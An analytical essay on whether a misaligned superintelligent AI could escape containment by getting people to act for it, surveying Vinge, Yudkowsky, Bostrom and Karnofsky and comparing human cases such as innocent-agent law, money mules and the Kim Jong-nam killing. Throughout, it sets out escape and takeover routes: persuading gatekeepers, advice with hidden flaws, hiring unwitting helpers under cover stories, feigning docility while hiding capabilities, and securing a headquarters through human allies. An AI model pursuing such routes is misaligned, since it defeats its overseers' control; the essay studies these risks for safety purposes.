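# Whether a superintelligent AI could use people to carry out hidden plans, and what that means for containing it

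## Confining an AI, and why people are part of the confinement

Containment, or boxing, is a proposal to run a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) under conditions that limit its access to the world, so that it can do no harm whatever its goals. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task, including planning and dealing with people. No AI released so far fits that description. One long-running worry is that a superintelligent system might act through the people around it, who can leave the room, spend money and talk to strangers. It might use payment, persuasion or deception to get them to carry out a plan whose purpose they do not know.

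### What the question takes for granted

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would oppose. This can happen without malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Collecting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not tell from good scores which goal the agent had learned. In another experiment in the report, human feedback on an AI's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

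"Goal" here means a steady tendency in what a system does. We can leave open whether the machine has wishes or experiences, because Bengio and colleagues define deception, persuasion and similar capabilities only by a system's outputs and their effects.

They also split the risk of losing control of an AI into three factors: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. The question of hidden plans assumes a misaligned superintelligence, which already has the propensity, and concerns only what such a system could do. How likely anyone is to build one is a separate and widely disputed question. Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think even human extinction is a plausible result. The assumption is harsh, but it suits the subject because confinement would be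 much less useful if engineers could be sure of an AI's goals.

Oversight means that people or institutions check what an AI does and have the power to stop it, as a guard with an off-switch would. It often appears together with containment, which is a separate measure, such as a locked door.

Researchers who write about containment usually have testing in mind. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, define it as keeping a system from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, and keeping the researchers' observations of it trustworthy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that equals or surpasses humans on almost all cognitive tasks.) *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes containment as a way to test and develop a system while looking for ways to make it safe in itself, not as a long-term solution.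 A related everyday practice is sandboxing, which Bengio and colleagues define as restricting an AI's ability to affect the outside world directly. The word "directly" matters because a sandbox can block a network connection but can't control what a person does after reading the AI's output.

### A computer, a screen and one operator

The simplest box is a computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no moving parts that could build or grip anything. It has a keyboard, a text screen, and one operator, meaning a person permitted to use a contained AI and read its output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) starts from much the same arrangement. It considers an oracle AI, which is an AI that acts only by answering questions, with no physical manipulators and only text messages for communicating with people.

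Suppose the operator of a confined AI asks it why a factory's medicine keeps spoiling, and it answers with a paragraph of text. Apart from the electricity the machine used, nothing outside the room has changed yet. (This assumes the box's designers have dealt with stray radio signals and software flaws, which are real concerns.) The operator then phones the factory and tells the manager to store one ingredient at a lower temperature, and the manager turns down a refrigerator a hundred miles away. The text affected the factory only because the operator acted on it.

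The phone call is an example of a human channel, which is any route by which an AI's output affects the world because a person acts on it. A human channel does not require a plot. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a language model that drew hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade. The model had no use for a crowd, but people believed its text and went.

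The laboratory could close the channel altogether by taking away the screen, or by forbidding the operator to act on anything it shows. That would make the AI harmless but also useless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that a truly leakproof system, one that lets no information out into our environment, "is impossible, or at least pointless". In the locked room it would be pointless, because people build an AI to get something out of it, and here whatever they get out has to go through someone who acts on it. Designers can narrow the output, even to a bare yes or no, but this makes the AI less useful, and harmful answers still reach the operator the same way useful ones do.

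The operator therefore has two conflicting roles, as the AI's overseer and as its only way out. She reads its output, can refuse to act on it and can switch the machine off, so if she is the only operator in the room, she provides nearly all the oversight. Armstrong accepts that a well-designed physical box would prevent every escape except by social engineering, which means working on people instead of equipment. He counts that as a definite achievement, because an AI with access to a manufacturing base would have a great many other ways to escape. He is right that it is worth having, but it makes containment depend on one person's judgement, and a superintelligence would be far better at dealing with people than the best humans are. Babcock and colleagues see the same weakness well below that level. They list convincing developers and operators to do dangerous things among the actions that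 a system of only human intelligence might have an incentive to take while being tested.

Bengio and colleagues also use the term *access* for the resources and channels through which an AI can affect the world, and *permissions* for its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code, starting a payment, opening an account or sending a message. The boxed AI has no permissions outside its own machine, but the operator has a bank account, a phone, a staff badge and colleagues who trust her. As long as she does what the text suggests, the AI can use all of these, and an inspector who checked only the machine's settings would find nothing wrong.

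### Release, harmful advice and outside help

Writers often discuss three different things under the heading of social engineering, or close to it. Armstrong, for example, discusses persuading a gatekeeper and booby-trapped inventions within a few paragraphs of each other. The three need to be separated because a precaution against one may do nothing against another.

The most familiar of these is release, in which a contained AI tries to persuade a gatekeeper, a person with the power to release it, to do so. For example, the AI convinces a laboratory director that it could end an epidemic if she connected it to the internet. The AI-box games imitate this situation, with one player as the AI and another as the gatekeeper. In the locked room, the operator is probably the gatekeeper too, since anyone who can carry in a laptop and a cable can make the connection. A larger laboratory could divide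 the roles, so that the person who reads the output cannot release the system.

Dividing the roles does not protect against harmful advice, which the operator can act on while the AI stays confined. For example, she asks for a better water filter, a factory builds the design, and the design has a flaw that nobody in the laboratory can see. Armstrong warns of "brilliant technology with undetectable 'poison pills'". An operator who distrusts the AI and would refuse every plea for freedom could still be wrong about the filter. Harmful advice requires only an operator who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and people would consult a superintelligence largely on questions where they cannot.

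Outside help means using people who have never heard of the system. For example, a machinist in another city might accept an ordinary fee to make a metal part from an emailed drawing and post it to an address. The director and the operator know that they are dealing with a powerful AI, and somebody has presumably warned them about it. The machinist has had no warning, has not agreed to guard anything, and sees the job as a routine order.

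One of these routes can make another easier. In a sealed room, the AI can reach the machinist only if the operator forwards the drawing, so getting outside help depends on her taking its advice first. Once released, an AI with a network connection can write to the machinist itself. But a plan might need only one of the three routes. If the flawed filter is the whole plan, the AI never has to leave the room or find a helper.

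Armstrong adds a slower danger, in which an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. Oversight would then be mostly ineffective, even with the box shut and the off-switch working. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control through over-reliance "passive" and distinguish it from the "active" kind, in which an AI system itself undermines control. A hidden plan belongs to the active kind, though a misaligned system could also benefit from dependence that arose for innocent reasons.

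### Most AI systems sit in no box

The locked room is a thought experiment, and in late 2026 people normally use AI under nearly the opposite conditions. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced in July that its models reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By 13 November, 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Like the operator in the thought experiment, each of them reads text from an AI and decides what to do about it, but without the locked room or the warnings. Even if only one in a million did whatever the chatbot suggested, that would be 1,200 people.

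AI agents go further than chatbots by using tools and taking actions towards a goal with little or no human supervision. What they can do has changed within the year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet plan and book travel. In September, OpenAI introduced an agent that makes travel arrangements and schedules meetings (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes these agents as always on and able to work on their own, with settings for access, permissions and approvals. In October, Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point" for shopping by AI (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) describes agents that search, text and shop on people's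 behalf, using search engines and phone lines designed for human users.

OpenAI still asks for a person's consent before its agent spends money. Its ChatGPT Wallet, available at first only to subscribers of one paid plan in the United States, gives the agent a payment token instead of the user's card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews and approves an action before the system carries it out. This arrangement may change, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the aim is to give agents more control eventually, although some retailers ban them from their sites.

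The scan is a good safeguard against theft because it confirms that the right person approved the purchase, but it can't confirm that the person knows what the purchase is for. If the agent were misaligned, the user approving the purchase would be in the same double position as the operator in the locked room.

People also have fewer chances to check on AI agents that run for longer. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, contrasted chatbots with agents that hold credentials, use the internet and work on a problem for hours or days. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said, according to *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

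None of these products is a superintelligence, but they matter because a superintelligence would probably arrive in a world that already uses them. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may face pressure to invest less in safeguards such as limited access and permissions when those safeguards are costly or slow to develop. If a company's agents already write messages and pay bills, confining a stronger successor would mean withholding those abilities from it, and customers would notice that they were missing.

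The question of hidden plans therefore covers both open and sealed systems, and the two call for different evidence. In an open system, a gatekeeper has little left to release; the nearest equivalent is a user who grants one more permission. The AI's advice reaches a very large public, and it can email the machinist. Carrying out a hidden plan from a sealed room is much harder. An AI that could do it through one operator and a text screen could presumably also do it with an email account and a payment token, but success with those tools would not show that it could succeed from inside the room.

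## The argument that an AI could act through people

A locked room and an open internet connection would give a misaligned superintelligence very different starting points, but the worry about both rests on one argument. Writers usually tell it as a story. As numbered premises, with the conclusion at the end, it runs like this:

1. The plan needs physical acts that people can perform.
2. The system can get people to perform them.
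3. Those people need not know what the acts are for.
4. Nobody else works out the purpose in time to stop the plan.
5. So containment that leaves a human channel open is not enough.

Containment aims to prevent harm whatever the AI's goals are, so a single workable plan would defeat it. A box that stopped ninety-nine plans in a hundred would be "not enough" in this sense, though still well worth building.

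The first four premises also have to hold for the same plan. Someone who accepts premise 1 with a secret factory in mind and premise 2 with a small errand in mind has not shown that both hold for either plan. To use invented numbers, if each of the four premises had an 80% chance of holding for a given plan, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the AI could try three independent plans with those odds, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one would work. But the attempts would hardly be independent, since a laboratory that caught the first one would presumably switch the AI off.

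Premise 1 is mostly a question for engineers, who can tell which tasks still require a human body and which a robot or program could do. The evidence on premise 2 comes from hiring, fraud and persuasion, including experiments in which an AI does the asking. The evidence on premise 3 comes from criminal law, which has long dealt with people who unknowingly carried out someone else's crime, and from the history of large secret projects. Premise 4 is harder to test because historians know when some secrets came out but not how many never did. The conclusion depends partly on another engineering question, which is how far a laboratory can restrict the AI's communication with people and still get something useful from it.

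Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A current model's failure to recruit anyone in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail. A success would be stronger evidence that a superintelligence could recruit people, because a more capable system could presumably do the same.

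### From a prisoner's advice to a couple of assistants

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was replying to Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that rate, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, and ten years takes about five minutes. Vinge adds that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but even one week would give it about 19,000 years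 of thinking.

Vinge contributed the idea that the prisoner's way out could look like an ordinary useful answer. In his original text, the masters free the prisoner themselves by following its advice. The revised text, *Technological Singularity*, mentions only "a way to escape", which might not involve the masters at all. Vinge gives no example of such advice, though, and his confidence rests entirely on the prisoner's extra time. That time is less useful for learning about the masters than it sounds, because if one of them takes ten seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits nearly four months for it.

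Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes a helper outside the laboratory. An AI finds someone on the internet and pays, blackmails or fools them into doing a small laboratory errand. Like the machinist with the emailed drawing, the helper may not know that an AI is involved. Someone who helps with a plan without knowing its purpose is an unwitting participant. Yudkowsky mentions the "right background story", which spies would call a cover story, a false but plausible account of what a project is for.

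Of Yudkowsky's three methods, payment and a good story fit premise 3 much better than threats do. Someone who accepts a fee for a dull job may never think about it again, but a blackmail victim knows that something is wrong and has a reason to go to the police. Yudkowsky imagined that the whole sequence might take about a week, and he was open about having made it up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells this example in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says that people find gullible internet users every day and talk them into following simple instructions. That seems right about the errand, but the other steps in the plan assume that the AI can solve hard scientific problems with very little trial and error.

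Bostrom adds a timetable. In his scenario, an AI first improves itself until it is far more capable than its makers. A covert preparation phase follows, in which it hides how capable it has become, pretends to be docile, escapes confinement if necessary and gathers resources. The open phase begins once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. This makes premise 4 more precise, because "in time" now means before the covert phase ends. During that phase, the AI must keep the helper from learning what the errand is for and the programmers from learning what their system can do. Either discovery could end the plan.

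Bostrom lists three ways the AI could get physical work done during the covert phase. It could hack robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", or earn money online and buy services. He thinks one pair of human hands would probably be enough. He says they would belong to a "pliable accomplice", which suggests someone who knows at least part of the plan, although the example he relies on would also work with someone who had been fooled. He also assumes that the superintelligence has no equal, so no comparable machine is watching it.

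*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) does not assume superintelligence. Its AIs can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely, and their advantage is their number. Karnofsky assumes that training one such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had the computers to train the system could instead run around 300 million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google.

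The population of AIs in Karnofsky's scenario runs on servers that people can turn off, so it looks for a "headquarters", property where it can run computers and factories without interference. The AIs recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy land in their own names. Karnofsky argues that the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect because the headquarters would officially belong to people. In a variant with just a few AIs, an outsider might see only some people renting a lot of servers for a trading business.

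The allies in this story do little manual work and mainly contribute a legal identity, which none of the earlier versions emphasizes. They also vary more in how much they know. An ally who believes in the trading business is an unwitting participant, while one who has accepted a promise of good treatment after a takeover is a knowing participant, someone who helps and understands the purpose. The plan in Karnofsky's story could also survive some suspicion. He expects warning signs, but thinks the scale of the threat could stay unclear until the headquarters was too strong for anyone to attack lightly.

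Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a small crew in his 2025 book with Nate Soares. In its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. They add that an AI could also get help simply by asking, and point to the users who demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o after OpenAI turned it off. That model had flattered people without any plan to win supporters. The episode is decent evidence that some people will openly take an AI's side, but demanding a product back takes much less commitment than carrying out a stranger's project in a laboratory.

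They also compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison supports premise 2, because it shows that a prisoner can direct people outside. It fits premises 3 and 4 poorly, because a crime boss's subordinates generally know that they work for a criminal, they belonged to his organisation before he went to prison, and we know about these bosses because the authorities found out.

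### What each version costs

The versions make different demands, and each has its own weak point.

| Version | People needed | What they know | How long the secret must last | What could most easily go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | At least one of the masters | Who gives the advice, but not where it leads | Until they follow the advice, within a few weeks | They ignore the advice or check it first |
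| Yudkowsky | One stranger | Little, except under blackmail | About a week | The errand achieves less than the AI expected |
| Bostrom | Probably one | Left open | The whole covert phase, of no fixed length | The programmers notice what their system can do |
| Karnofsky | A few allies or many | Anything from nothing to nearly everything | Until the headquarters can protect itself | An ally talks, or the AIs fail to coordinate |
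| Yudkowsky and Soares | Perhaps a couple, with laboratory access | Left open | Not stated | The assistants refuse, or colleagues ask questions |

The versions have different weak points, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. The objection that conspiracies always leak is strong against a Karnofsky scenario with hundreds of allies, but much weaker against a scenario in which a single stranger did a single job. Stricter rules about acting on an AI's advice would hinder Vinge's prisoner but would do nothing about an AI that already has an email account.

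Defenders of the argument, in turn, cannot fairly combine Yudkowsky's single helper with Karnofsky's merely human-level AI, because nobody has described a plan that works with both. The versions with very few helpers require an extraordinarily capable AI that works out almost everything itself and leaves only an errand for people to do. Karnofsky requires much less of each AI, but his plan needs an enormous number of them, along with property, money and people over a longer period. How far extra intelligence can reduce the number of helpers is a separate dispute. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, records the computer scientist Ernest Davis's doubt that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

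In a recent variant of the argument, the AI uses more people and tells each of them less to try to get around the trade-off. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports Krook's argument that an AI could divide a criminal plan among separately hired workers, each with a task that looks harmless. That would help support premise 3, but every extra worker is another person who might notice something, so premise 4 may be harder to defend.

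### Which plans need people at all

Premise 1 is close to certain in the locked room, where the operator is the only way out, but its word "needs" is too strong outside the room.

Some plans involve little or no physical work. Bostrom mentions taking over political processes, manipulating financial markets, distorting the flow of information and hacking existing weapon systems. Karnofsky points out that customers generally don't have to turn up in person to rent server time, so an AI could pose as one, sign a contract digitally and send the payment. Plans like these still affect people and often depend on how they react. But a voter who believes a false story, or a company that sells computing time to a false customer, is not a recruit in the sense of premise 2, because nobody has to give them a task.

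Robots could take over part of the physical work. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, a judgement they support mainly with recent progress in training robots in simulation. If they are right, a sufficiently capable AI could control robot bodies well as soon as it had access to them. It might get that access by hacking the robots or manipulating their owners, or a company might put it in charge of a fleet. But somebody would still have to own, house, power and repair the robots, and an AI that gained access by deceiving an owner would have acted through a person to get it. Replacing workers with robots would also remove people who might have refused to help.

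A robot also couldn't replace the human allies Karnofsky describes, whose names the AIs would use. If a plan requires a leaseholder or a company director, that has to be a person or a convincing imitation of one on paper. How convincing the imitation must be depends on how carefully the landlord or the bank checks. Software may already be enough to rent a server. Buying a factory is probably harder, though Karnofsky thinks some people would knowingly make deals with an AI.

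Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, came at the question from the most extreme goal. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try. They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things:

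- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

If it lacked any of them, the attempt would fail.

The third requirement combines premises 2 and 4. The fourth adds a difficulty that is easy to miss in stories about a single helper. An AI that depends on people for electricity, repairs and spare parts cannot get rid of them until it has replaced them, and a single errand would not give it a new power grid. Bostrom's answer is that the helper's work lets the AI build its own machinery, so the argument again depends on whether the technology would work. But extinction is also an especially demanding goal. A misaligned system whose goal was money, influence or a place to run undisturbed could rely on people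 indefinitely and would not have to meet the fourth requirement.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people had lost control, an AI could set them tasks, possibly on a false pretext, and would have no reason to hurry. That may be true, but it assumes the AI already has the control that the hidden part of the plan was supposed to gain. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are about the period before then, when people can still switch the system off.

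Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form, which is all the argument about containment requires. Many plans would be easier with people's help, and a plan from inside a sealed box requires at least one person to act. If robots or software could do everything, a hidden plan would no longer have to go through people, but that would not make a box with a network connection safer.

### Institutions, rival states and the use of a story

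The stories include little politics. Karnofsky's AIs appear in about 2036, in a world that has done little to prepare for them. But if human-level AI looked close, the United States and China would probably each treat the other's lead as a threat to its survival. They would compete for chips and raw materials, put much of the research under military control, and might even attack each other's facilities. An AI looking for a quiet piece of land would have to find it while intelligence services were already searching for hidden computing centres.

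It would also be hard to put so many AIs to useful work. The manager of a trading firm who was suddenly given a million new staff would have to invent jobs for them and decide who reports to whom. New products have to go through design, trials, approval and manufacture, and competitors would lobby against them at every stage. Copies of an AI might organise themselves better than people do, but it would still take work to make hundreds of millions of them useful.

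Institutions can also change the rules when one player becomes too successful. In a discussion in *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagines a trading AI that acquires a large share of the world's wealth. Another replies that the world would sooner close the electronic markets and make people buy shares in person, on paper, than tolerate such dominance. The details are a joke, but the serious objection is that electronic holdings give an AI power only as long as courts, banks and governments recognise its ownership.

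Rivalry between states could also make a hidden plan easier. A government in an arms race would want research sites with their own power supply, strong physical protection and a small, isolated staff. Such a site would closely resemble Karnofsky's headquarters, and people would have built it without any manipulation by the AI. State secrecy would keep outsiders from asking questions, whether the project served the government or the AI. But the site would also have guards and counter-intelligence officers whose job is to be suspicious. Geopolitics makes Karnofsky's particular story less likely, but it does not clearly make premise 4 less likely.

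The usual reply to all such objections is that the stories are examples of what could happen rather than predictions. Bostrom warns against fixating on details that are "in any case unknowable", and treats any concrete scenario as at best a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. Karnofsky calls his account of the headquarters speculative and offers it as a set of examples. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* similarly argues that people can reason a good deal about AI takeover without a specific scenario in mind, although concrete scenarios help with preparation and motivation.

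This is a fair answer to the objection that events will not unfold as Karnofsky describes, but it is less convincing against the claim that institutions would block any plan of this kind. A scenario gives a lower bound only if the whole plan would work in a world with banks, customs officers and rival governments. Bostrom also stipulates that the AI will not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day people can foresee its failure. Under that rule, a flaw in the scenario never counts against the argument, because the AI would have found a better plan. The rule may be reasonable for a true superintelligence, but the argument then rests mainly on the assumption about intelligence, and the scenario adds little.

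The stories are more useful for identifying situations to investigate. In each, an ordinary person has to follow advice, run an errand or sign a lease. Researchers can study how people behave in such situations, and who else would notice, without first working out how an arms race would end.

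## How much the participants know: from accomplice to innocent agent

A person who helps an AI by following its advice, running its errand or signing its lease could know everything about the plan or nothing at all. How much they know affects whether they would refuse and how much the police could learn by questioning them. The terms *knowing participant* and *unwitting participant* describe the two ends of this range, and some people fall between them.

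### One job, five states of knowledge

Suppose the machinist who receives a drawing by email is making a metal part for a machine that will hurt people. He makes the same part in every row of this table, and only what he knows changes.

| What the machinist knows | What he could reveal | What might make him stop |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wants the part, and he knows what the machine will do | Nearly the whole plan | Conscience, fear of prison, a quarrel over money |
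| He suspects a crime and takes care not to ask | The odd details that made him suspicious | Someone telling him outright, or a risk that outgrows the fee |
| The customer is an AI, but he thinks the part is for a water pump | That an AI is ordering parts, and where they go | Learning that nobody authorised the order |
| He thinks a small engineering firm wants a pump part | The drawing, the address and the payment | Anything that spoils the story, or just a better-paid job |
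| He knows what the machine will do, but thinks he works for a human criminal | The plan, with an invented person in charge of it | Whatever would stop any accomplice, and perhaps learning that the boss is an AI |

He is a knowing participant if he understands what the machine will do and an unwitting one if he believes the drawing is for a pump, whether or not he knows who he is working for. The operator of a boxed AI is normally unwitting too, because she can't be sure what the advice is for, even though she knows it comes from an AI.

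Keeping a helper ignorant creates a risk for the plan. An accomplice could reveal the most, but he has a good reason to keep quiet because he has committed a crime. A man who believes the story about the pump has no such reason. He may mention the strange job to a friend, and he will probably show the police the drawing if they visit.

How much his evidence harms the AI depends on how tightly the AI is contained. If it is supposed to be in a sealed room, the news that it has ordered a part should be enough for the laboratory to switch it off. If AI agents already do people's shopping, nobody would find the order unusual. An accomplice who believes he has a human boss could mislead investigators without lying to them. They might prevent the crime but spend months looking for a man who doesn't exist, while the AI kept running.

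### What criminal law means by an innocent agent

In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the child. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. *11.3 Innocent agency*, the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the country's criminal code, uses the case to explain the doctrine that the law treats an innocent agent's act as the act of whoever brought it about. The mother was guilty of murder because she intended the baby to die, although she never gave the dose herself.

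Lexplug's *People v. Acosta*, a study brief on *Michael* that carries the wrong case name, adds that the nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. She apparently suspected nothing, but she still failed to carry out the plan, because a person who doesn't know what a task is for doesn't know that it matters. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) retells the much older case of *Saunders & Archer*, in which a plan failed in a similar way. A husband who wanted to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple, but she ate some of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, and the wife was innocent.

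An AI that relied on unwitting people would face the same difficulty. It could pay only on delivery or ask for photographs of the finished work, but the more it insisted that people follow a dull request exactly, the odder the request would look.

"Innocent" in this doctrine means free of guilt, so an innocent agent need not be ignorant. The Attorney-General's Department extends the principle to people the law excuses because of insanity, and to someone who collects stolen goods under threat. The blackmailed helper in Yudkowsky's scenario might therefore count as an innocent agent despite knowing that something was wrong.

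Conversely, a thief can know that he is stealing without knowing that the money will pay for an AI's servers. He is guilty of theft but an unwitting participant in the AI's plan. Criminal courts consider what a person knew about the crime, and they could establish that fully without anyone learning what the crime was for.

Wilful blindness limits the protection, so that helpers can't stay innocent by refusing to look. The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough. Under this test, a machinist who never wonders about the part stays innocent, but one who notices a triple fee and an instruction to burn the drawing, and then cuts the customer off before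 he can explain, may not. Krook applies the same idea to people whom AI agents hire, and suggests that a "don't ask questions" approach might supply the guilty mind that a conviction requires.

The doctrine also assumes that a guilty person is using the innocent agent. Krook points out that an AI cannot legally have criminal intent, so if its user intended no crime either, there may be nobody to convict. He proposes changes to the law to close this gap. The gap does not protect a knowing helper, because a court can convict him even when it cannot convict whoever gave him the task. The threat of prison can therefore discourage accomplices and people who avoid asking, but not someone who sees nothing wrong with the job.

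### Money mules, and how people move between categories

Criminals who steal money online need other people to move it. A money mule is someone who transfers funds on another person's behalf, often through their own bank account. The FBI runs an Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, and IC3's *Money Mules* divides these people into three groups:

- *Unwitting* mules do not know that they are part of a larger scheme. They generally believe that they are helping a romantic partner or an employer.
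- *Witting* mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind. A bank may have warned them, and they go on opening accounts.
- *Complicit* mules know their role. Some advertise their services and recruit others.

The FBI's term "witting" is confusing because it describes someone who avoids finding out rather than someone who fully understands. "Complicit" better describes a knowing participant, at least as far as the money laundering goes.

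IC3 adds that witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. According to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, they catch on as the fraudster's explanations become less plausible, or when a bank closes their account and sometimes tells them that fraud was the reason. A U.S. Department of Justice booklet says that those who continue do so for financial gain or because they are unwilling to acknowledge their role.

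So people may keep helping after they stop believing the cover story. Under Premise 3, participants need not know what their acts are for, but some will work it out, fully or partly, and carry on. By then they have taken the money and perhaps broken the law, and in the romance cases stopping would mean admitting that the partner was never real. An AI planning a long series of transfers could expect some helpers to become suspicious and stay, but it could not easily tell in advance which ones would go to the police. A single errand avoids this problem because the helper has little time to compare explanations.

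Innocence also protects people less than the old poisoning cases suggest. According to a later version of IC3's *Money Mules*, mules face prison, fines or community service "even if unwitting". The notice is meant to frighten people away from easy money, and it does not explain how this warning fits with the fact that many of the offences it lists require proof of intent. But a mule who has read it has another reason to hide what happened, even if she did not knowingly do anything wrong.

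### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for television. If that is true, they were innocent agents in a murder.

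A bar owner who was a friend of Huong's told Vietnamese police that she had introduced Huong to a "Korean man" who wanted to make a "funny video", according to the South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-nam murder suspect explains how North Koreans recruited her*. Siti Aisyah told police that another North Korean had hired her for a prank show. In Gulf Times' *Murky details emerge in Kim Jong-nam's murder* (2018), the lead investigator says she described playing 14 pranks in Kuala Lumpur in the five weeks before the killing, for $100 to $600 a session. She said she had played them in airports, hotels, shopping malls and a train station.

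The story was well chosen. Huong had already acted in two ordinary prank videos for a Vietnamese YouTube channel, at about $13 each, according to Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*. A television prank also explains why the performer has to surprise a stranger, touch him and run off.

Huong also took part in rehearsals. Eleven days before the killing, a camera at Hanoi airport recorded her running up to a government employee and apparently touching his face. Two days before it, she approached someone at Kuala Lumpur airport and apologised afterwards, as The Columbian's *Video of fatal attack on Kim Jong Nam shown at women's trial* reports. A person who has done this several times without hurting anyone has good reason to expect the next time to be harmless too, and no longer has to rely on the organiser's word.

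The police saw the practice sessions as training for a murder. Malaysia's police chief said the women had practised at two shopping centres and knew the substance was toxic, according to Malaysiakini's *'Women applied toxic substance with bare hands, practised at KLCC'*. Video showed them hurrying to separate restrooms with their hands held away from their bodies, and the lead investigator noted that Huong had not apologised to Kim. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that in August 2018 the judge ruled both women had a case to answer. He was not persuaded that it was a prank and had no doubt that they had rushed to wash off the poison.

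The hand-washing is the hardest fact for the defence to explain, but it doesn't prove that the women knew they were using poison. The police chief said someone had told them to wash their hands afterwards, and an organiser could have said that to a person who thought the liquid was harmless. Huong wore a top with "LOL" printed on it, and police arrested her when she returned to the same airport two days later. Someone who knew she had just poisoned a man there would have had good reason to stay away. In The World's *Why this reporter thinks the two women accused of killing Kim Jong-un's* (2017), the journalist Doug Bock Clark, who had traced Siti Aisyah's life across three countries, said it was "very unlikely" that she had killed on purpose. But the trial was only just beginning, and he said he wanted to see the full evidence.

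No court decided what the women knew. In March 2019, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti Aisyah. In a letter to Indonesia's law minister, the attorney-general cited the "good relations" between the two countries, as Rodzi, Leong and Yulisman (2019) report. Huong pleaded guilty the following month to causing harm by dangerous means. She was sentenced to three years and four months, and Malaysia released her early that May, according to The Fiji Times' *Murder at the airport*. The women were probably deceived, but the outcome doesn't rule out that one or both had begun to suspect something by the last day, as money mules do.

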